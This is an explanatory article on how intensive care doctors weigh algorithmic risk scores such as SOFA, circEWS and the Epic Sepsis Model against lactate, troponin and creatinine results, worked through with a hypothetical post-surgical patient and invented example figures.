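# How intensive care clinicians use algorithmic risk scores alongside laboratory results and their own judgement

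## Risk scores in the intensive care unit

A risk score is a number that estimates how likely a patient is to have or develop a condition, or to die, within a stated time. Intensive care units (ICUs), the hospital wards for patients whose organs are failing or may soon fail, have used risk scores since the early 1980s. Doctors at first added them up from a printed table. Software now calculates many of them from the electronic health record and updates them as new data arrive. The scores usually estimate the risk of sepsis (life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by the body's response to infection), acute kidney injury (AKI, a rapid fall in kidney function that doctors define by a rise in creatinine or a fall in urine output), general deterioration, or death.

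Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, found that 71% of American hospitals ran predictive models inside their record systems in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. Of the hospitals with such models in 2023, 92% used them to predict inpatients' risks or how their illness would progress. Only about half of the hospitals surveyed responded. The survey also counted whole hospitals, so it does not show how often intensivists (doctors who specialise in intensive care) look at a score before making a decision.

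### A decision at the bedside

A hypothetical patient, a woman of 64, is on her second day after bowel surgery. Her mean arterial pressure has fallen from 75 to 66 mmHg over two hours, her heart rate is 112 and her urine output has slowed. Her lactate, a blood marker that can rise when the circulation fails, was slightly high when last measured two hours ago. Her creatinine was last measured in the early morning. She may be bleeding, short of fluid, infected, or merely reacting to a painkiller.

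The intensivist can give fluid, which helps if the patient is short of it but can otherwise build up in her lungs. A vasopressor, a drug that tightens the blood vessels, would raise her blood pressure without treating the cause. Antibiotics would treat an infection that is still unconfirmed. The intensivist can also order blood cultures, a repeat lactate and a scan, call a surgeon or senior colleague, or reassess the patient in half an hour.

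Clinicians make this choice using data of different ages. Hyland, Faltys and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning for early prediction of circulatory failure*, used records from an ICU in Bern, where monitors updated some values every two minutes and the database held close to 5,000 different variables. New laboratory results come only when someone sends blood for testing, so a doctor may be reading a blood pressure from a minute ago alongside a creatinine result from early morning.

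Intensive care doctors have little time to weigh a risk score. *Structure and concept of ICU rounds* surveyed intensivists from 390 German ICUs, and the morning rounds they described work out at about 4.3 minutes per patient. For *Decision volume and temporal workload structure as dissociable correlates of fatigue* (Hieber, Schiessl and colleagues, 2026), an observer shadowed five doctors in one German surgical ICU and counted a median of 474 decisions per twelve-hour shift. About 90% were small, such as stopping a drug in a stable patient. Roughly 10% were medium, such as taking a patient off the ventilator after a successful breathing trial, and only 8 of nearly 18,000 were classed as large. The sample was tiny and the team devised its own severity scale, but the results suggest that most decisions a score might affect are minor and quick, and that the doctor will make another within a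 couple of minutes.

In *How can we… use AI to support clinical decision-making in intensive care?*, Kildal (2026), an ICU doctor, explains that if extubation, the removal of the breathing tube, happens too early, the patient may need the tube again, while waiting too long exposes the patient to complications from the ventilator. Software can at least process all the data an intensive care unit produces, whereas clinicians, Kildal adds, can take in only a fraction of it.

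### From printed table to streaming model

The early scores did not attempt that. APACHE, the Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation, dates from 1981, and its best-known version was published in *APACHE II* (1985). The doctor looks up points for 12 routine physiological measurements and adds more for age and previous ill health, giving a total from 0 to 71. The table in the Merck Manuals' *Acute Physiologic Assessment and Chronic Health Evaluation (APACHE) II Scoring System* uses the worst value of each measurement from the past 24 hours. Across 5,815 admissions to 13 hospitals, patients with higher totals were more likely to die in hospital. The developers proposed the score for sorting patients in trials and comparing hospitals. It suits those jobs better than it suits the woman with the falling pressure, whose total would stay the same while she got worse.

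The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) is closer to a bedside tool. Lambden, Laterre and colleagues (2019), in *The SOFA score*, trace it to a 1994 consensus meeting whose members wanted to describe organ failure over time rather than predict outcome. It gives 0 to 4 points to each of six systems (lungs, brain, circulation, liver, clotting, kidneys), again using the worst value in each 24 hours. Suppose the patient's creatinine is 1.4 mg/dl (1 point), her platelets 140 (1 point), her mean pressure 66 without vasopressors (1 point) and her ratio of blood oxygen to inspired oxygen 280 (2 points), with the liver and brain normal. Her SOFA score is 5. If it was 2 yesterday, she has met one criterion for sepsis, since a rise of 2 or more is now part of the definition. The doctor has to establish separately whether an infection caused the rise.

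Streaming models, which recalculate the risk score as new data reach the record, shorten the interval between scores from a day to hours or minutes. *Forecasting ICU Acute Kidney Injury with Actionable Lead Time* traces the development of such models for acute kidney injury (AKI). Hospitals began with electronic alerts that fired once creatinine had risen. Researchers then built models that made a single prediction from the first day's data, and later models that updated the score continuously. The best known of these continuous models, by Tomašev and colleagues, was trained on the records of 703,782 American veterans in six-hour steps. *Does Artificial Intelligence Make Clinical Decision Better?* reports that it predicted 55.8% of all AKI episodes in hospital and 90.2% of those that went on to need dialysis.

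Hyland and colleagues' system, circEWS, works faster. Every five minutes it estimates the risk of circulatory failure in the next eight hours. The team defined circulatory failure as a lactate of at least 2 mmol/L together with either a mean arterial pressure of 65 mmHg or less or treatment with drugs that support the circulation. On past records, circEWS predicted 90% of these episodes, most of them more than two hours ahead. Its two most influential inputs were lactate and blood pressure, which are also part of the definition. Comparable products for sepsis and general deterioration include eCART and the Deterioration Index from the record-system vendor Epic. Some newer models use no laboratory results. *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability* describes one that uses only heart rate, blood pressure, breathing rate and oxygen saturation, read once a second.

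### Risk, alert, recommendation

The clinician may receive a risk ("18% in the next eight hours"), an alert, or a treatment recommendation. These differ in how much someone has already decided for the clinician.

To turn a risk score into an alert, somebody must choose a threshold, which means deciding how many false alarms are acceptable for each early detection. They must also decide how often the alarm may repeat. A score that updates every five minutes updates 288 times a day, so a false-alarm rate of only 1% per update would mean almost three false alarms per patient per day. Hyland and colleagues limited repeat alarms by silencing circEWS for 30 minutes after each alarm, unless the patient's circulation failed and recovered in the meantime.

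A treatment recommendation, unlike a risk score, requires a claim about what would happen under each option. A model can correctly predict that a patient will probably get worse without predicting whether fluid would help her. Gao, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care*, describe a system that recommends one of two forms of breathing support, high-flow oxygen or a ventilator mask. In 1,261 ICU stays, patients whose treatment happened to match the recommendation needed invasive ventilation less often. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the patients whose doctors chose differently may have differed in ways that were not recorded. Among the hospitals with predictive models in Chang and colleagues' survey, 43% used them to recommend treatments in 2023, less than half the share that used them to predict inpatient risk.

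Ward staff know that a sepsis alert is usually followed by antibiotics, fluids, closer monitoring and a senior review, so the alert can act as a recommendation even though it does not explicitly make one.

### How good is the score?

Suppose a model watches 1,000 patients, of whom 100 will develop AKI. All the numbers here are invented.

| | Develop AKI | Do not | Total | Average predicted risk |
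|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 | 47% |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 830 | 2.4% |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 10% |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without it whom the model does not flag, here 810 of 900, or 90%. A doctor who has just received an alert wants to know how many flagged patients develop AKI. That share is the positive predictive value (PPV), here 80 of 170, or 47%.

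Now let the condition be rarer and keep the model exactly as good. If only 20 of the 1,000 patients will develop AKI, the model flags 16 of them. It also flags 10% of the other 980, which is 98 people. The PPV drops to 16 of 114, or 14%. In general,

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)),

where prevalence is the share of patients with the condition. When that share is small, the second term in the denominator swamps the first, because a small fraction of a very large healthy group still outnumbers a large fraction of a small sick one. (The ratio of the two flagging rates, 80% to 10%, is a likelihood ratio, the factor by which an alert multiplies the odds of the condition.)

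The same thing happens with real patients. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction*, tested an AKI model in the Korean hospital where they had developed it and on an American ICU database. Specificity was about 87% in both places, and sensitivity was higher in the American data. The PPV still fell from 48.2% to 28.6%, because 11.4% of the Korean patients had AKI, compared with 4.9% of the American ones. These figures are for recognising AKI at its onset, which is easier than predicting it in advance. The American share is low for an ICU, partly because the study required at least 72 hours of data before the injury. This excluded patients whose kidneys failed early, which lowered both the prevalence and the PPV.

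Sensitivity and specificity also depend on the threshold. Gao and colleagues cite one sepsis model with a specificity of 98% that caught 26% of cases, and another with a specificity of 64% that caught 90%. To compare models without fixing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC, which is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The table's 100 sick and 900 healthy patients make 90,000 such pairs, so an AUROC of 0.9 would mean that the model orders 81,000 of them correctly. *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score* reports that the 2025 revision of SOFA, tested on 3.34 million ICU stays, had an AUROC of 0.79 for death in the ICU, compared with 0.77 for the original score.

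A model with a high AUROC can still raise too many false alarms. When Lee and colleagues simulated continuous monitoring with a threshold of 0.5, the model with the best AUROC in their first test (0.961) raised alerts for more than 98% of the patients who never developed AKI. A model with an AUROC of 0.924 did so for 7 to 8%. The threshold may explain part of this gap, because the model with the higher AUROC had performed best at 0.62.

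AUROC does not measure this, because it depends only on how the patients are ranked, not on the size of their predicted risks. Calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies, does take size into account. In the table, the flagged patients had an average predicted risk of 47%, and 47% of them developed AKI, so on average the model is well calibrated for that group. If the model had given them an average risk of 70%, the doctor would have expected 119 cases and seen 80, even though the ranking, and therefore the AUROC, could be the same.

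### Following advice, rightly and wrongly

None of these measures records what the clinician did, so researchers classify decisions by both the quality of the advice and the clinician's response to it. The category names below follow *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, an experiment on comparing photographs of faces.

| | Clinician follows it | Clinician does not |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Appropriate acceptance | Under-reliance |
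| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate rejection |

Over-reliance means following a score or recommendation when it is wrong and one's own assessment would have been better. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring it when following it would have been better. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice instead of checking other evidence. It often leads to over-reliance, which can happen even when no alert sounds. For example, 20 of the 830 unflagged patients above go on to develop AKI, and a doctor who assumes one of them is safe because there was no alert has followed wrong advice.

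In two experiments outside the ICU, doctors accepted wrong advice and rejected correct advice. In *Do as AI say*, physicians often failed to dismiss inaccurate diagnostic advice, whether they were told it came from software or from a colleague. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists switched answers in only about 10% of cases where their first answer was wrong and the software's was right.

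The two-by-two table leaves out what the clinician thought before seeing the advice. If the intensivist had already ordered antibiotics when the sepsis alert appeared, she agreed with it but did not rely on it. Such agreement was common in the face-matching experiment, where people's first answers already matched the software's in 89% of the cases where it was right. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) therefore adds the first judgement to the table, which gives it eight cells instead of four. In one of these, a person starts out wrong, receives wrong advice and stays wrong. The two-by-two table counts this as over-reliance, although the advice did not change the person's judgement.

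A risk score alone is hard to classify as right or wrong for a single patient. If a well-calibrated model gives five patients a 20% risk each and one of them develops the predicted condition, the model was not wrong about the other four. Clinicians can judge whether the scores were accurate, and whether doctors gave them the proper weight, only by looking at many patients.

For the same reason, a good outcome does not prove that a doctor was right to rely on the score. Suppose doctors gave preventive treatment to all 170 flagged patients in the invented ward. Ninety of them would never have developed AKI, so unless the treatment itself did harm, they would leave with healthy kidneys and look like successes for the alert. Likewise, the woman with the falling blood pressure may get antibiotics because of her sepsis score and recover, even though she had no infection and needed only fluid. To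 judge the decision, one has to ask what her doctor knew at the time and what would probably have happened without the antibiotics.

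## What lactate, troponin and creatinine can and cannot show

Much of what the doctor knew at the time about the woman with the falling blood pressure came from blood tests. Suppose the laboratory measured her lactate, troponin and creatinine at 06:00, two hours before the decision described earlier, and again at 12:00 and 18:00. In between, the doctor gave her fluid and started noradrenaline, a vasopressor. All the values are invented.

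| | 06:00 | 12:00 | 18:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate (mmol/L) | 2.3 | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| Troponin T (ng/L) | 48 | 165 | 310 |
| Creatinine (mg/dl) | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Treatment since the last sample | | 1 litre of fluid, noradrenaline from 10:00 | 2 more litres, higher noradrenaline dose |

Healthy people usually have a lactate below 2 mmol/L and a troponin T below 15 ng/L. Her creatinine was 0.8 mg/dL at a check-up four months before the operation. All three markers are therefore abnormal in every sample, and each has several possible causes.

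### Lactate

Cells break glucose down into pyruvate, which their mitochondria burn with oxygen. If oxygen runs short, pyruvate accumulates and cells turn it into lactate. A doctor who sees a high lactate therefore suspects first that too little blood is reaching the tissues. Bakker and Singer (2026), in *How to use lactate levels to guide septic shock resuscitation*, accept that poor perfusion is common in patients with septic shock but think lactate is better understood as an indicator of bodily stress, because many other things also raise it.

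Adrenaline, for example, raises lactate even when there is plenty of oxygen, because it drives muscle to break down glucose faster than the mitochondria can use the product. Both the body's own adrenaline, which surges in any severe illness, and adrenaline given by drip have this effect. The review *Lactate* (2023) cites several studies that found normal or slightly raised oxygen levels in the muscles and other tissues of patients with septic shock, which is evidence against the idea that their lactate came mainly from a lack of oxygen.

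A high lactate can also mean that the body is removing it too slowly. The liver clears about 70% of lactate, according to *Severe hyperlactatemia in unselected surgical patients* (2022), and the kidneys clear much of the rest, so a patient with a failing liver may have a high lactate while producing it at a normal rate. Sepsis seems to slow removal as well. In an experiment described in *Effects of dexmedetomidine and esmolol on systemic hemodynamics and exogenous lactate clearance* (2016), within an hour animals in shock from a bacterial toxin were clearing lactate at a tenth of the normal rate, and poor blood flow to the liver did not explain the drop.

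Seizures raise lactate because convulsing muscles need more oxygen than they receive. The level can be alarmingly high a few minutes after a seizure and close to normal an hour or two later, without any treatment of the circulation. Metformin, high doses of propofol (a sedative), thiamine deficiency and large infusions of lactate-containing fluid can also raise it.

Lactate changes faster than the other two markers, and a bedside analyser can measure it within minutes, so it is tempting to aim treatment at lowering it. How it responds to treatment depends on why it is raised. Bakker and Singer describe experiments in which researchers reduced animals' cardiac output by bleeding them or compressing the heart. Lactate rose sharply, then quickly returned to normal once blood flow recovered. In experimental sepsis, restoring blood flow often did not lower lactate.

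A doctor who keeps giving fluid until the lactate is normal may be treating a problem that fluid cannot fix. The ANDROMEDA-SHOCK trial compared lactate with capillary refill time (how long a fingertip takes to regain its colour after being pressed) as the guide to treatment in septic shock. Overall, outcomes did not differ significantly. A later analysis of the same data suggested that patients did worse if their lactate had not fallen adequately after two hours and staff kept treating them to improve blood flow. The investigators made that comparison after the trial ended, so it is a reason for caution more than proof of harm. It supports Bakker and Singer's advice to read lactate together with capillary refill, and to look for another cause if refill is normal and lactate stays high.

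*Review of the Predictive Value of Biomarkers in Sepsis Mortality* (2024) reports a study of 1,060 patients with septic shock in which the lactate level after six hours predicted death better than the percentage fall did, although doctors often say that the trend matters more than any one value. Arithmetic may explain some of this. A patient whose lactate falls from 10 to 6 mmol/L has cleared 40%, and one whose lactate falls from 3 to 2.4 has cleared only 20%, but the first is still far sicker. The six-hour level also reflects how the patient has responded to treatment. To work out the cause, however, a doctor needs the sequence of values and needs to know what happened between them. The woman's lactate fell by 16% between noon and 18:00. If her doctor had chosen adrenaline instead of noradrenaline, it might have risen over the same six hours while her circulation improved.

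### Troponin

Troponin is a protein that helps heart muscle contract, and damaged heart cells release it into the blood. After a coronary artery becomes blocked, the level usually begins to rise within about three hours, peaks within a day or so, and can stay high for a week or more. Laboratories set the upper limit of normal at the 99th percentile of levels in healthy people.

A troponin level above that limit shows injury to the heart muscle. To diagnose a myocardial infarction (heart attack), a doctor also needs to see the level rise or fall and to find evidence of ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the muscle. That evidence may be chest pain, changes on the electrocardiogram (ECG), or a scan showing that part of the heart wall has recently stopped moving properly.

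Even then the artery may be open, because heart muscle can run short of oxygen when the supply drops or the demand rises. *Contemporary Challenges and Strategies for Diagnosing and Managing* (Kościanek, Zabawa and colleagues, 2026) lists anaemia, fast heart rhythms and respiratory failure as the most common triggers. Cardiologists have long used "type 1" for an infarction caused by a ruptured plaque and clot, and "type 2" for one caused by a mismatch between oxygen supply and demand. *Top Things to Know* (Nedungadi, 2026) summarises a new international definition, published in August 2026, which replaces the numbered types with primary, secondary and procedure-related infarction, though nearly all the research so far uses the numbered types.

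The distinction matters because a patient with a blocked artery may need it opened urgently, along with drugs to prevent clotting, whereas a patient with a mismatch mainly needs treatment for its cause. Troponin alone does not separate the two well. It typically rises steeply after a blockage (type 1) and more modestly in a mismatch (type 2), but Kościanek and colleagues cite a large cohort in which the two groups overlapped. The first values of troponin I, a related protein, were between 30 and 493 ng/L for the middle half of type 1 patients and between 22 and 147 ng/L for the middle half of type 2 patients, so nearly all of the type 2 range lies within the type 1 range.

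Sepsis can raise troponin without an infarction, perhaps because heart cells become leaky or tiny clots form in the smallest vessels. In chronic kidney disease, the level may be high for months. Successive readings of 48, 50 and 47 ng/L would suggest a long-standing elevation, while the woman's readings of 48, 165 and 310 ng/L show that something is injuring her heart now. These readings don't identify the cause, and her failing kidneys may be adding to the rise by clearing less troponin.

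Ostermann, Lo and colleagues (2014), in *A prospective study of the impact of serial troponin measurements*, took regular troponin samples and ECGs from 144 patients admitted to a London ICU with non-cardiac problems. Troponin T was raised in 84% of them. Cardiologists read the ECGs without knowing the troponin results, and the team combined the two tests to class 14% of patients as having a definite infarction and 27% as having a possible one. The treating doctors, who did not see the research results, had suspected an infarction in only 12 of the 59 patients in these two groups.

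Some of the unrecognised cases were probably missed heart attacks. But abnormal ECGs are common in critical illness, and 68% of the patients who met the criteria were septic on the day they did so. Some of the "possible" infarctions may have been injury from sepsis in patients whose ECGs were abnormal for another reason. Mortality did not differ significantly between the recognised and unrecognised groups, but one group had only 12 patients, so the study could have detected only a large difference. Troponin levels overlapped here too. The median was 73 ng/L in definite infarction and 55 ng/L in patients with a raised troponin and no ECG changes, one of whom reached 1,337 ng/L. The woman's result of 310 ng/L would fit either group.

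### Creatinine

Muscle releases creatinine at a fairly steady rate and the kidneys filter it out. When the kidneys filter less, creatinine builds up, and doctors infer from the rise that kidney function has dropped. They usually diagnose acute kidney injury (AKI) using criteria from Kidney Disease: Improving Global Outcomes (KDIGO), an international guideline group. A patient meets the criteria if creatinine rises by at least 0.3 mg/dl within 48 hours or to 1.5 times its baseline within seven days, or if urine output stays low for six hours. Doctors then grade the injury by creatinine or urine output, whichever gives the higher stage.

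| Stage | Creatinine | Urine output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1.9 times baseline, or a rise of at least 0.3 mg/dl | Below 0.5 ml/kg per hour for 6 to 12 hours |
| 2 | 2.0 to 2.9 times baseline | Below 0.5 ml/kg per hour for 12 hours or more |
| 3 | At least 3 times baseline, or 4.0 mg/dl or more, or the start of dialysis | Below 0.3 ml/kg per hour for 24 hours or more, or none for 12 hours |

If the woman weighs 70 kg, the threshold of 0.5 ml/kg per hour is 35 ml an hour. Suppose she has passed about 28 ml an hour since 06:00. She reaches stage 1 by urine output at noon and stage 2 at 18:00. Urine output often changes sooner than creatinine, but it can also mislead. Stress hormones reduce it after surgery even when the kidneys are healthy, and diuretics increase it even when they are injured.

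Creatinine lags behind the injury, and a simple calculation shows by how much. Suppose her kidneys normally clear 90 ml of plasma a minute and that this suddenly halves to 45. Creatinine will eventually double, from 0.8 to 1.6 mg/dl, but it spreads through all the water in her body, about 36 litres, and takes time to build up there. After t hours the level is

creatinine = 1.6 − 0.8 × e^(−t/13.3),

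where 13.3 hours is the 36 litres divided by the remaining clearance. The level passes 1.1, a rise of 0.3, after a little over 6 hours, and passes 1.2, or 1.5 times baseline, after about 9. She has lost half her kidney function from the first minute, and a sample two hours later would show a creatinine of about 0.9. The same delay applies in recovery, when creatinine can stay high after filtration has improved.

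Retained fluid hides the rise further by diluting the creatinine. Suppose her creatinine has reached 1.2 mg/dl, enough for stage 1, and she then retains 4 litres from a drip. The same amount of creatinine is now spread through 40 litres of body water instead of 36, so the result falls to 1.08 mg/dl. That is 0.28 mg/dl above her baseline and 1.35 times as high, so she no longer meets either criterion, although her kidneys have not improved. A doctor can roughly correct for this by multiplying the result by the new volume of body water and dividing by the old. If she has kept all 3 litres she received by 18:00, her 1.8 becomes 1.95.

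Muscle mass determines how much creatinine the kidneys have to clear. A frail patient may normally have a creatinine of 0.4 mg/dl and would meet the criterion for AKI at 0.6, which many laboratories would report as normal or even low. Patients also lose muscle during a long stay in intensive care, so their creatinine can gradually fall even if their kidneys have not recovered.

### Which baseline?

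The KDIGO ratios need a baseline creatinine, which is often unknown. In *Machine learning clinical prediction models for acute kidney injury*, Kamel Rahimi, Ghadimi and colleagues (2023) could find no earlier creatinine for about 64% of the ICU admissions in the American database they used. Researchers have filled this gap in different ways, and the team counted 18 variations of the baseline across at least 27 AKI studies.

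One option is to use the lowest value from the first day in intensive care as the baseline. Suppose the woman's was 1.2 mg/dl, measured yesterday morning. She would then have no AKI at 06:00 and only stage 1 by 18:00, whereas with the 0.8 mg/dl from her check-up as the baseline, she already has stage 1 at 06:00 and stage 2 by 18:00. The first-day value misses the part of the injury that happened before or during the operation.

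Another option is to assume that the patient's kidneys used to filter at 75 ml/min per 1.73 m² of body surface and work backwards. For a woman, the version in Kamel Rahimi and colleagues' paper is

baseline = (75 / (186 × age^(−0.203) × 0.742))^(−0.887).

At her age of 64, the formula gives 0.81 mg/dl, which happens to match her check-up result. But if she had unrecorded chronic kidney disease and her usual creatinine was 1.3, the formula would still give 0.81. Her 06:00 result of 1.4 would then look like AKI when it was close to her usual level.

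Kamel Rahimi and colleagues tested how much this matters for prediction. They made three datasets from the same pool of 44,410 admissions, each with a different baseline, and trained models on first-day data to predict who would develop AKI on the second or third day. They excluded patients who already had AKI on the first day. Of the remaining patients, 21.0% developed AKI when the baseline was the lowest first-day creatinine. The figure was 18.3% when the team also used the formula to find and exclude patients who had arrived with AKI, and 16.7% when the baseline was the average of earlier results, or the formula's estimate where there were none.

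The models' performance also changed, as measured by the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and PPV into a number between 0 and 1. The best type of model scored 0.50 with the first-day baseline and 0.43 with each of the others. The higher score does not show that the first-day baseline is better, because AKI was more common under that definition, which by itself tends to raise the PPV and so the F1 score. The definition also depends on the lowest first-day creatinine, which the model receives as an input. After examining the false alarms, the team redefined the baseline as the average of all results from the 180 days up to ICU admission, and the F1 score rose to 0.58, with a sensitivity of 63% and a PPV of 54%.

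Changing the label therefore raised the score from 0.43 to 0.58, a larger gain than many papers report for a new algorithm. When two AKI models report different accuracy, a reader should check whether they used the same baseline before concluding that one is better. At the bedside, an alert that looks false may come from a model whose definition of AKI differs from the doctor's, and finding an old blood test may resolve the question faster than discussing the algorithm.

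### Two readings of the same results

The woman's results fit septic shock. The join in her bowel has leaked, the infection has widened her blood vessels, and her blood pressure has dropped. Her lactate is high because some tissues are short of blood and because adrenaline and inflammation have changed how her cells use glucose. Her heart is releasing troponin under the strain, and her kidneys are failing from low blood pressure and inflammation. Her lactate fell partially after fluid and noradrenaline, as it might if treatment had restored some of the blood flow.

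These results also fit a heart attack. In that case, a coronary artery became blocked overnight, and the left side of her heart now pumps too little blood. The chest pain went unnoticed because she was on strong painkillers. Troponin is rising because heart muscle is dying. Lactate is high because blood flow is poor, and creatinine is rising because the kidneys get less blood. Noradrenaline has raised the pressure in her coronary arteries, so her heart is pumping slightly better and lactate has fallen a little.

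Septic shock is defined by the need for a vasopressor to keep the mean pressure at 65 mmHg and a lactate above 2 mmol/L in a patient who is not short of fluid. By noon she may meet both criteria under either reading, so they can't settle which is right. The definition applies only once the doctor has established sepsis. The three abnormal markers are not three separate pieces of evidence either, since one fall in blood flow can raise them all.

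The doctor has to go back to the patient. These are the textbook contrasts.

| | Septic shock | Low output after a heart attack |
|---|---|---|
| Hands and feet | Often warm at first | Cool, sometimes mottled |
| Gap between systolic and diastolic pressure | Often wide | Often narrow |
| Neck veins | Usually flat | Often swollen |
| Lungs | Clear, unless they are the source of infection | Often crackles from fluid |
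| ECG | Fast rhythm, non-specific changes | Changes in the territory of one artery |
| Ultrasound of the heart | Vigorous, or weak all over | One region of the wall moves poorly |
| Oxygen left in blood returning to the heart | Normal or high | Low |
| Signs of infection | Fever, worsening abdominal pain, a leak on the scan | Usually absent |

None of these is decisive. A septic patient who is short of fluid can have cold hands. Two days after bowel surgery, most patients have a sore abdomen and many have a mild fever. The ultrasound is probably the most useful single test, but sepsis can weaken the heart too. *Cardiovascular Diseases in the Critically Ill* (2026) also warns that the ejection fraction, the share of its blood the heart pumps out with each beat, can mislead in septic shock because widened vessels make it easier for the heart to empty. A poorly moving region may also be the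 scar of an old infarction, so an earlier scan is worth looking for.

She may have both conditions. Sepsis lowers the pressure in the coronary arteries and speeds up the heart, which can cause a supply-demand infarction in someone whose arteries are already narrow. Her doctor might start antibiotics at once, because delay is dangerous if she is septic. The doctor might also hold off on strong anti-clotting drugs until the ECG and ultrasound are done, because she could bleed from the surgical wound. Fluid is standard early treatment for septic shock but riskier if her heart is failing, so a small amount followed by a reassessment is safer than a large one. Whatever she receives will alter her next results, so the doctor reading them needs to know when each treatment was given.

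### Algorithms that read serial troponin

Several groups have built models for interpreting a series of troponin results such as 48, 165 and 310, but nearly all are for people who arrive at an emergency department with chest pain.

The most detailed recent example is FAST-NSTEMI, from Champetier, Lopez-Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning for diagnosing non-ST-segment elevation myocardial infarction*. It estimates the probability of a heart attack without the classic ECG pattern for which doctors open the artery immediately. It uses two troponin T results, the time between them, age, sex, creatinine, the time since the pain began and four ECG features. The model works with troponin's rate of change, which for the woman's first two samples would be 117 ng/L over 360 minutes, or about 0.33 ng/L per minute. Doctors can therefore take the second sample whenever it suits, whereas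 the standard European rule requires it after exactly one hour.

At a Heidelberg hospital not involved in its development, the model had an AUROC of 0.96. It sorted 77.1% of patients into "infarction unlikely" or "infarction likely", compared with 72.8% for the European rule, so fewer were left waiting for more tests. However, its PPV for "infarction likely" was lower, at 62.9% against 68.4%. The model also overestimated risk there, and the team suggests that hospitals may need to recalibrate it before use. The AUROC may be slightly inflated because the cardiologists who made the final diagnoses had also used troponin.

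*First-line risk stratification with machine learning models facilitates rapid triage* (2026) describes a Taiwanese model developed and tested on the records of 15,096 emergency patients. The model uses the results of 23 routine tests from the first blood sample. Combined with the one-hour rule, it classified 85.3% of patients within an hour. Better classification does not guarantee better health. In RAPIDxAI, a trial in 12 Australian emergency departments, doctors in half of the departments had AI support when a patient's troponin was raised. The American College of Cardiology (2024) reports that these doctors' patients received more evidence-based care but had no better cardiovascular outcomes at six months.

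These results do not carry over to intensive care. Half the patients in the FAST-NSTEMI data had a first troponin T of 8 ng/L or less, and much of the model's value is in helping clinicians send such people home safely. In Ostermann and colleagues' ICU, the median was 45 ng/L and only 16% of patients never had a raised value, so there would be few patients in whom the model could rule out a heart attack. FAST-NSTEMI's developers also excluded patients on dialysis, and the two-sample model was less accurate in people with poor kidney function, who are common in intensive care.

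FAST-NSTEMI also has an easier task than the intensivist. It counts type 1 and type 2 infarctions together, whereas the woman's doctor wants to know whether an artery is blocked. Kościanek and colleagues describe an attempt to separate the two types by adding two other blood markers to an algorithm based on serial troponin. The expanded algorithm reached an AUROC of 0.80, and its developers called the results preliminary.

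The models that do cover critically ill patients have other aims. *Prognostic analysis of sepsis-induced myocardial injury patients using propensity score matching* (2025) presents one that predicts which patients with sepsis will develop heart injury. *Interpretable machine learning identifies immune-inflammatory and immunothrombotic biomarkers for myocardial injury* (2026) describes another, for severe pneumonia, developed on 287 patients at one hospital. Its developers defined heart injury as a raised troponin I, with no scan to confirm the cause, so the model cannot have learned to distinguish a blocked artery from the effects of infection.

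## How charted data become a score

A streaming model has to turn results like the woman's into a new risk score every few minutes, although some are hours old and others are still in the laboratory. The Epic Sepsis Model is a useful example because hundreds of American hospitals run it and several independent teams have tested it. Epic released version 1 in 2018 and version 2 in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 95 health care organisations, with a total of 731 hospitals, were using version 2 in August 2025, while more than 100 still used version 1.

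### Building the model

Developers first choose the inputs. For version 2 of its sepsis model, Epic started with 900 candidate variables and ended with 66 features (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, 2026). These features come from age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nurses' assessments, medicines given, procedures and earlier use of health care (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, 2026).

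The next step is to set an observation window, which is how far back the model looks, and a prediction window, which is how far ahead it predicts. *Progress in sepsis prediction models* (Mou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that sepsis models are usually designed to warn 4 to 24 hours in advance. From the data in the observation window, software can calculate each measurement's latest value, its change since the previous one and how much it has varied. The model would then receive the woman's noon lactate of 4.4 mmol/L along with its rise of 2.1 since 06:00. Without the rise, the model would treat her the same as a patient whose lactate had fallen from 8 to 4.4.

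At 11:45, however, her latest lactate result is almost six hours old. Developers can carry the old value forward, fill the gap with a typical value, or leave it blank. Dutta and colleagues' copy of version 2 left gaps blank, except that it assumed a patient was breathing room air if nobody had charted any oxygen treatment. That is usually right, but a patient whose nurse forgot to chart the oxygen mask would look healthier than she was.

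Epic advises hospitals to disregard version 2's scores in the first hour if the patient has no complete blood count yet, because these scores vary too much. In Wong and colleagues' study, 9.8% to 30.1% of patients with sepsis, depending on the health system, met the sepsis criteria within that first hour and without a blood count. The researchers had to exclude these patients, so the accuracy figures do not cover them.

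To train the model, developers also need to know which past patients had sepsis and when it began. Nobody records that moment, so software infers it from the chart. Wong and colleagues counted an infection as suspected if staff ordered a culture of blood or another body fluid and gave at least two doses of antibiotics, the first between 72 hours before the order and 24 hours after it. They counted the patient as having sepsis if the SOFA score also rose by 2 or more around the same time.

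This label depends on what staff did as well as on the patient's illness. A patient with sepsis whom nobody treats counts as not having it. If the woman with the falling blood pressure has had a heart attack, but her doctor takes cultures and gives two doses of antibiotics as a precaution, she will probably count as a case of sepsis.

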